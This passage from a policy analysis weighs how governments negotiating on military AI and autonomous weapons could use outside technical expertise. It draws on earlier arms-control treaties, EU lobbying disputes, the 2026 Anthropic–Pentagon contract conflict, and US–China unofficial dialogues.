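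Stasavage finds support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes about opening parliaments to the public and a more recent one about opening meetings of EU ministers. Fingleton and Raith reach a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* for negotiators whose skill is uncertain. When their superiors can watch, the less skilled ones bargain more aggressively to look more skilled than they are.

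These models concern the pressure that audiences put on negotiators, and technical advisers need not be an audience. A campaigner who publishes a daily report on who said what creates the pressure Stasavage describes, but an engineer inside a delegation who has to keep its discussions confidential does not. The theory therefore supports private bargaining much more than it supports excluding experts.

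Governments can also get around openness. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which uses data on EU ministers' meetings from 1990 to 2019, argues that when formal meetings open to the public, negotiators have a reason to move sensitive discussions to informal breaks. Outsiders may then be admitted only to meetings where little is decided, as happened to the CCW's observers when states did the final drafting without them.

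Private negotiations can also harm the governments excluded from them. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of World Trade Organization disputes, accepts that states are more likely to settle in private, but argues that privacy lets them make deals that disadvantage other countries. For example, if the United States and China agreed privately on which AI models were safe to export, they might choose a standard that favored their own companies.

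### Starting with a few states

A small group can add members over time. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) recommends that states seeking a demanding agreement start with the states that want it most and admit others one after another, according to their preferences. This eases the "breadth-depth trade-off", the tendency of agreements with more members to demand less of each.

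Suppose five states want limits of strictness 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, where 10 is the strictest. If all five negotiate by consensus and each refuses anything stricter than it wants, they can agree on nothing stricter than 2. If the three that want the strictest limits negotiate first, they can agree on 6. The other two may later prefer joining at 6 to staying outside, and if changes need consensus, they cannot weaken the limit after they join.

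Founding a treaty with some states and admitting others later works only if the others have a reason to join. Downs and colleagues test their argument on the European Union and twenty environmental agreements, and the EU can offer newcomers access to a huge market. A weapons treaty gives states a reason to stay out, because they can keep their weapons while rivals that join give theirs up. Members can offset this by attaching benefits to membership, as the chemical weapons treaty does by restricting trade with outsiders. Access to advanced chips might serve the same purpose in an AI treaty, but the few states that control the chips would have to be among the founders.

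### Studies of outside participation

Research on the EU partly supports the fear of delay. Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013), in *The effect of stakeholder involvement on legislative duration*, found that when officials consulted outsiders while preparing a law, lawmakers later took longer to agree on it. But restricting who could comment saved no time compared with open consultation. Chalmers (2014), in *In over their heads*, examined more than 750 EU proposals and argued that the effect depends partly on whether officials have enough staff to process the submissions. Processing them is harder for a two-person delegation from a small country than for the European Commission.

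Vikberg's *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* provides the broadest evidence on outsiders who attend meetings. He counted the outside groups and the decisions in 15 bodies of eight global organisations between 1975 and 2017. In the stricter of two sets of tests, he compared two bodies of the same organisation in the same year, so that a crisis affecting both would not distort the result.

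Outside participation had no overall effect on the number of decisions. Ten more groups were associated with about 4 or 5 percent more decisions where groups could take an active part, for example by making statements, and with 1 or 2 percent fewer where they could only watch. The benefit shrank as the number of groups rose. Vikberg's rounded coefficients suggest that extra groups stopped helping somewhere between 170 and 600, well above the 92 groups that applied to the Global Mechanism.

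Silent observers were thus the least useful kind, although admitting them looks like the cautious compromise. Vikberg found no clear difference between business groups and groups representing citizens. But he counted decisions without measuring how long they took or how good they were, and a body can adopt many trivial resolutions. The eight organisations deal with subjects such as health, trade, labour and whaling, and none negotiates arms control.

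Governments may also be more willing to join a treaty that gives outsiders access. Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer (2020), in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, studied 154 countries and 178 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2011. Treaties that let non-state groups attend members' meetings were about 3 percentage points more likely to be ratified in a given year, a modest effect that can build up over time. For treaties that offered assistance to developing countries, the increase was 6 or 7 points.

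Admitting many kinds of group and making their access permanent helped, but giving them deeper rights, such as a vote, had no clear additional benefit. Negotiations can also admit observers under a less strict rule than the Global Mechanism's. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, admits a qualified observer unless at least a third of the parties present object. The eight states that objected to organisations in 2026 make up far less than a third of the UN's membership.

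The study covers access to meetings held under a finished treaty, not to the original negotiations, which is an important limit for this debate. Governments may also write generous access rules into treaties they already like, in which case the rules would not be causing the ratifications.

The evidence on the strength of agreements also comes from environmental negotiations. According to Vikberg, *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations* (Böhmelt and Betzold, 2013) found that states make stronger commitments when more environmental groups take part. Weapons talks could easily be different, because a government may fear that an arms limit will leave it open to attack, which is rarely a concern with a rule on fisheries.

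### Ten days in Moscow

The limited test ban of 1963 is the best-known success of small, closed talks. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on July 15 and initialled a text ten days later. The US Senate approved the treaty in September, and it took effect in October.

A small group could trade quickly. The Soviets disliked two American proposals, an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and a clause letting states withdraw. The Americans gave up the exception and kept the withdrawal clause. A bargain like that is much harder to make if a hundred governments each have to approve it.

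However, the ten days came after nearly five years of talks in larger and smaller groups. Western governments had already proposed a draft partial ban in 1962. The main obstacle to a complete ban had been disagreement over inspections of suspected underground explosions. The United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Early in July 1963, Nikita Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which made the dispute over inspections irrelevant.

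The small group finished quickly largely because it had dropped the hardest question. Its members stopped their own atmospheric tests, which had been spreading radioactive fallout around the world, but they gave up a complete ban and moved their testing underground. France and China, which had no part in the talks, refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

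### Fourteen months to ban landmines

The campaign against anti-personnel mines shows that negotiations that include outsiders can be quick. In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning them.

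Austria drafted a treaty banning landmines, and governments that wanted a ban settled the text in Oslo in September 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, attended the talks and could speak, but only states could vote. The process took 14 months from invitation to signature, and 122 states signed.

No country had a veto at the Oslo conference, which could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay before some obligations took effect. The other countries refused, and it did not sign. In the CCW, which decides by consensus, the United States could have blocked agreement until its demands were met. The campaigners evidently did not slow the talks much, and they may have sped them up by holding governments to the deadline.

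Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, after the CCW failed to start negotiations on a ban in 2006. The process took 22 months, from February 2007 to December 2008. Outsiders also supplied useful technical evidence. Some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that rarely fail to explode, because unexploded ones kill civilians later. In 2007 the charity Norwegian People's Aid published research on a self-destructing model that had failed about 1 percent of the time in tests but about 10 percent of the time in Lebanon. The final treaty bases its exemption on design features, including having fewer than ten bomblets that each weigh more than four kilograms, and not on failure rates.

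| | Nuclear tests, 1963 | Landmines, 1996–97 | Cluster munitions, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 10 days, after nearly five years of earlier talks | 14 months | 22 months |
| Who decided | Three nuclear powers | Mostly states that wanted a ban | Mostly states that wanted a ban |
| Outside groups | None at the table | Campaigners and the Red Cross spoke | Campaigners and the Red Cross spoke |
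| What they gained | The main testing powers accepted limits | A complete ban | A ban with narrow technical exemptions |
| What they gave up | A ban on underground tests | The participation of the United States, Russia and China | The participation of the United States, Russia and China |

Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But Russia never joined and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the treaty by February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty without the major military powers can lose members that feel threatened by those powers.

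This matters for the proposal to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, where states have been discussing them for thirteen years. The majority could probably write a treaty within two years without a veto. But the strongest armies expect to depend on autonomy, whereas mines were a fairly cheap, old weapon that many armies could do without. A separate process also needs diplomats, and Just Security notes that states of all sizes already struggle to keep up with UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space.

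### When the technology changes during the talks

Mines changed little between Ottawa and Oslo, but AI would keep advancing during negotiations. If the computation used to train leading models doubles every six months, the rate Ansari reports, it grows about fivefold in the 14 months of the landmine process and about 13-fold in the 22 months of the cluster-munition process. Over four years, the length of the second UN working group on cyber security, it grows 256-fold. A threshold that covered only the largest models when talks began could cover many more by the end.

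This is a good reason to hurry, but rushed negotiators can later spend more time fixing mistakes than they saved. The Wassenaar members needed four years to correct their spyware controls. Two months of comments from security researchers beforehand might have made that correction unnecessary.

Negotiators in a hurry can also be tempted to leave out whatever is hardest to check, as they did in Moscow. A quick AI agreement might, for example, limit only the initial training of models and leave developers free to improve them in other ways. Negotiators might accept that gap to get an agreement, even if engineers had warned them about it.

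They would then need an easy way to close it. The 1963 treaty, which its three original parties had agreed in ten days, required the consent of all three for any amendment. In January 1991, its members held a conference in New York on extending the ban to underground tests, but the United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could veto it.

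## What are the risks of including companies, and which forms of participation reduce them?

Companies can influence the governments that have a veto over a treaty. In the talks on biological weapons, drug companies' objections gave the US government another reason to refuse inspections. AI companies could influence governments in the same way, and several now sell to armed forces that a treaty might restrict.

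### Will companies write rules that suit themselves?

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains influence over the rules that should restrain it. This is because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more about their products than officials do. Officials who recognise their own ignorance ask the companies for advice, although the companies are "not disinterested". Diplomats who want companies' help because they lack expertise will therefore also find it hard to tell when that help is biased.

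The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows that opening a process to many people does not give them equal influence. Thirteen experts began drafting the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment on it. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from lobbying papers and interviews with people involved that technology companies had more access than others and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI", according to Euronews (2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among these companies.

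The same groups later compared companies' lobbying papers with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights*, 2026). The closest match concerns data in which codes replace people's names. The trade association DigitalEurope wanted the law to stop treating such data as personal when the recipient could not reasonably identify anyone, and the Commission proposed much the same thing.

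Other matches are weaker. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data if answering would take "disproportionate effort", whereas the Commission would let companies refuse if the person "abuses" the right. On automated decisions, the campaigners themselves thought insurers had more influence than technology companies. The Commission also wanted to cut regulation to make Europe more competitive, so it might have proposed some of these changes without any lobbying.

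Keeping companies out of treaty talks would not stop them from lobbying ministers at home. The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million a year in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to campaigners. Because many of the industry's lobbying papers were public, the campaigners could compare them line by line with EU texts. Nobody outside can make that comparison when a company advises a delegation privately, so formal submissions may make corporate influence easier to detect.

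Companies also lobby against one another. In the 2026 US elections, technology executives and investors backed Leading the Future, which campaigned for lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an AI safety advocacy non-profit with ties to three rival campaign funds, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million by late June and "pro-safety" groups nearly $28 million, and judged that AI companies had got very little in return.

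Negotiators can use such rivalries to test each company's claims. But competitors may agree on points that serve them all, such as keeping inspectors away from their model weights or making rules too expensive for newcomers to follow. Negotiators need advice on those points from people with no stake in the industry.

### Companies that supply the armed forces

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon on its classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026)). The companies agreed to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of their technology, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Such companies could lose business if a treaty limited military AI, and they have reason to avoid offending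 a large customer.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a company can lose by offending a government customer. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

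Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because officials could legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing and use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

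The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts and presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

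Two courts reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was unresolved in November.

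Diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons need to hear from developers when a technology is not ready for use in war. Amodei's warning is more credible because it cost Anthropic business, although a reputation for caution may also attract customers. Other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses a military use, so they may be less frank at a UN meeting. But if negotiators excluded every military supplier, they would lose the people who know best what a supplier can monitor or switch off.

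### Two companies with similar red lines

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims to have the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also claims that its contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's had.

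The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The protection therefore depends heavily on what those rules require. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the government could not weaken the protection by changing them later.

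OpenAI also argues that running its models only in the cloud keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would need the model on the weapon itself or on another device in the field. But under the CCW expert group's description of September 2026, an autonomous weapon system can consist of components "operating together", so a model in a distant data centre that chose targets for a drone might count as part of one. Negotiators would learn more from hearing both companies and an independent engineer than from hearing OpenAI alone.

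Public disagreement between companies may have improved the contract. On March 2, four days after Amodei warned about records the government could buy, OpenAI added wording that prohibits using "commercially acquired" personal information to track Americans. OpenAI did not credit Anthropic, and other critics may have raised the same problem.

OpenAI opposed the Pentagon's designation of its competitor Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A company's engineers may therefore disagree with its management or its government customers, so negotiators have good reason to invite some technologists as individuals.

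### Can experts talk without giving away secrets?

Companies worry that rivals will learn their methods, and governments worry that enemies will learn how to misuse a model. One limit Singer suggests for the US–China talks is that neither side should explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data.

The two countries can still compare much about their tests. If each tests whether a model would help somebody make a dangerous virus, their experts could discuss how many biologists took part, how long the test lasted and what score would delay a release, without exchanging the questions or the model's answers. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to what Anthropic had found. The two organisations could therefore compare their findings without first agreeing to share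 their methods.

Company engineers can help officials decide what to withhold, but they will also want to protect commercial secrets that have little to do with security. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that companies would open their algorithms to outsiders, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). One possible compromise is to follow the chemical weapons treaty, under which inspectors can check the facts they need without seeing the whole plant. Officials can also meet competing companies separately, although this takes longer.

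### Who speaks for countries without large AI companies?

Large companies can afford to send staff to every meeting. If no one else can, negotiators may mistake the views of a few American and Chinese companies for those of the whole industry, or even of everyone the technology affects. At the 2025 session that Digital Watch reported on, George Aden Maggett, a judge on Egypt's Supreme Court, raised the imbalance of power between companies in rich countries and people in poorer ones, including civilians who die in attacks involving AI.

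Inviting smaller companies helps a little. The Indian and Turkish companies at the June 2026 exchanges on military AI presumably had different interests from Microsoft's. But many countries have no company that could represent them, and even a local company may not speak for the people who use AI or suffer its effects.

Users in poorer countries may also know things that developers do not. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross warned at the same session that systems may not work as intended in a new setting. A Kenyan officer who has tested a foreign targeting system on local terrain could tell negotiators more about that problem than the California engineer who built it.

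### Will officials lose responsibility for decisions?

In the Anthropic case, the government complained that a supplier might gain too much control over the armed forces. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had already agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and that no private company should be involved in them. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could rule out broad types of use in advance.

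The dispute also shows that when lawmakers and diplomats leave these questions unanswered, officials and suppliers settle them in contracts that the public may never see. In July 2026, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" in its deals with the eight companies. A company that openly advises treaty negotiators, without a vote, has less power over public policy than one that settles the limits in a secret contract.

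EU Cyber Direct's *Closing the Risk Gap* (2026) warns of another risk, that states may use non-state participants for political purposes as consensus becomes harder to reach. For example, a government that opposed inspections could invite a friendly company to testify that inspections were technically impossible. Other delegations could ask the company for its evidence and have their own engineers check it.

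The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gave non-state participants a larger role than most forums do. Under the plan in Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, a member state and a non-state participant would jointly chair each thematic discussion and help design it. This arrangement is reasonable for exchanging experience, but it would be riskier in a treaty negotiation because a chair can influence which disagreements delegates discuss and what goes into the next draft.

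### Comparing the ways of taking part

Negotiators can get technical help in several ways. The table gives rough judgements of what each offers.

| Form | Knowledge | Cooperation from companies | Time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologists inside delegations | Quick advice on drafts, even in closed sessions | Little, unless companies lend staff | Almost none | Loyalty to a past or present employer |
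| Public call for comment | Wide; good for finding unexpected problems | Some; companies can warn of duties they could not carry out | Weeks or months, preferably before talks begin | Large companies may send the most detailed comments |
| Technical working group | Deep, including practical trials | Potentially the most | Months or years, partly before talks begin | Leaks, or an excuse to postpone decisions |
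| Independent scientific panel | Careful summaries of research | Little | Little of the negotiators' time | Findings may be late or too general |
| Track 1.5 and Track 2 | Frank discussion of early ideas | Some, if companies attend | Little of the negotiators' time | Officials may ignore the results |
| Industry roundtable | Practical experience of products and customers | Some, but voluntary | Little of the negotiators' time | The sponsor may influence the agenda |

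Putting technologists in delegations is the easiest way to catch a bad definition before states agree on it. It also avoids most of the objections to including companies, because the technologists need not work for one. If a company lends a technologist, the government should keep that person away from questions that directly affect the company's profits.

A public call for comment reaches people officials would not have thought to invite. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, proposed one for the US–China talks in an article for ChinaTalk shortly before the September 2026 summit. After the leaders' meeting in May, the US government had asked for public comments on a new US–China Board of Trade, and Kimmel wanted it to do the same for AI safety. Officials would ask which safety efforts need the other government's help, what early signs of danger to look for in freely downloadable models, and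 which industry practices both governments might endorse.

Kimmel calls this an "easy" win, and Washington could do it without Beijing's agreement. Comments can identify problems that officials miss, as security researchers' comments did on the American draft rule on spyware. But Beijing could learn from published answers what worries American companies most. Officials could accept confidential answers to a few sensitive questions and publish a summary.

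A technical working group suits problems that need experiments, such as checking the size of a training run without seeing the model. Kimmel suggests a US–China group that would start with one or two subjects and easy exchanges of information before moving to closer cooperation. Engineers could report what worked and how often it failed, while governments decided how much error they would accept.

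An independent scientific panel is better at establishing what researchers already know. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in the resolution that also set up the Global Dialogue. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. Their yearly report summarises research without prescribing policy.

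These rules make it difficult for any company or country to dominate the panel. However, its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it cannot advise the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons. It also relies on existing research, and companies keep much of what they know about their models secret. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, so it may give their findings little weight.

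Industry roundtables offer more direct contact with companies. UNIDIR and Microsoft set up the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in March 2024, with experts from China, Russia, the United States and Britain as well as Namibia, Ecuador, Kenya and India. At its 2025 session, the Indonesian naval officer Bagus Jatmiko warned that commanders under pressure might accept an AI system's answer because it confirmed what they already believed. A rule that only requires human approval would not solve that problem.

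RAISE's organisers hope to challenge monopolies "in the hands of the few", yet Microsoft, which helped found RAISE, is one of the world's largest companies and supplies AI to the Pentagon. There is no evidence that Microsoft has steered the discussions to suit itself. But He mentioned that the roundtable has had trouble finding money, and a forum with few other funders may be reluctant to annoy a rich partner.

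### Have unofficial US–China dialogues influenced officials?

Experts from the United States and China have discussed AI privately for years. Brookings' *From Geneva* draws on seven years of a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, and covers shared concerns about cyber and biological risks. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counted 12 such dialogues between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel.

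Documented cases in which one of these dialogues changed an official position are much harder to find. Singer, who convenes Track 2 meetings, recommended in May 2026 that the two governments start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. By November, Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing. The idea may have reached officials through unofficial talks, but they could also have got it from companies, their own staff or Singer's published article.

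It is also unclear whether Track 2 discussions influenced the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Experts could have helped prepare it, but the United States had already made the same commitment on its own. Participants usually keep Track 2 discussions confidential, which helps them speak freely but makes the discussions' influence hard to prove. The best evidence would be an official's account of taking a proposal from a particular meeting into the formal talks.

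Who takes part in these dialogues may limit what they can contribute. Xu and Sun complained in 2024 that most participants were foreign policy and military professionals, and argued that this kept the discussion on geopolitics and neglected technical safety. They thought scientists could make the talks less political by working together on tests and benchmarks. But they gave no figures, and AI safety specialists have since become more involved in such talks.

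A dialogue of scientists alone might instead be too optimistic about what official talks can achieve. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from Track 2 or AI safety work to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every subject.

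The poll was tiny, and Kimmel found the participants mostly through personal contacts. Still, the difference makes sense, because former diplomats have seen a spy balloon or a visit to Taiwan derail their work, while scientists may know better which dangers are urgent and which tests are feasible. The two groups would be more useful meeting together than separately, especially if serving officials joined them and reported back.

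### Disclosure, voting and money

Participants should disclose who employs and funds them, what shares they own, and whether their employer sells to a military. If a participant calls a limit on autonomous weapons unworkable, delegates need to know whether that person's company would lose a contract because of it. Companies could report that they have a classified contract without revealing what it covers. Disclosure helps delegates decide which claims to check with somebody else, though it does not remove bias.

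Most forums already deny outsiders a vote, which keeps governments formally responsible for the result. Companies can still influence the text informally, which is another reason for states to credit outsiders' advice openly, as EU Cyber Direct proposes. If states did this, other delegations would know which company's advice had led a state to change a definition, and could ask a competitor or an academic to examine that advice.

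EU Cyber Direct also says that states should choose participants from different regions and kinds of institution, and not on political grounds. Experts from poorer countries will need money to attend. The CCW's sponsorship programme already helps delegates from developing countries pay to attend its meetings, and other forums could extend the idea to engineers and academics. Companies could pay into a common fund, but the UN or the experts' own countries should choose the recipients, because experts might hesitate to criticise a company that had paid for their travel.

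EU Cyber Direct recommends national platforms where governments and outside experts can talk regularly. Paying for travel to a single conference would not be enough. A small foreign ministry could use such a platform to ask a local engineer about a draft months before the meeting, and the engineer could answer follow-up questions by phone if the text changed overnight in Geneva.
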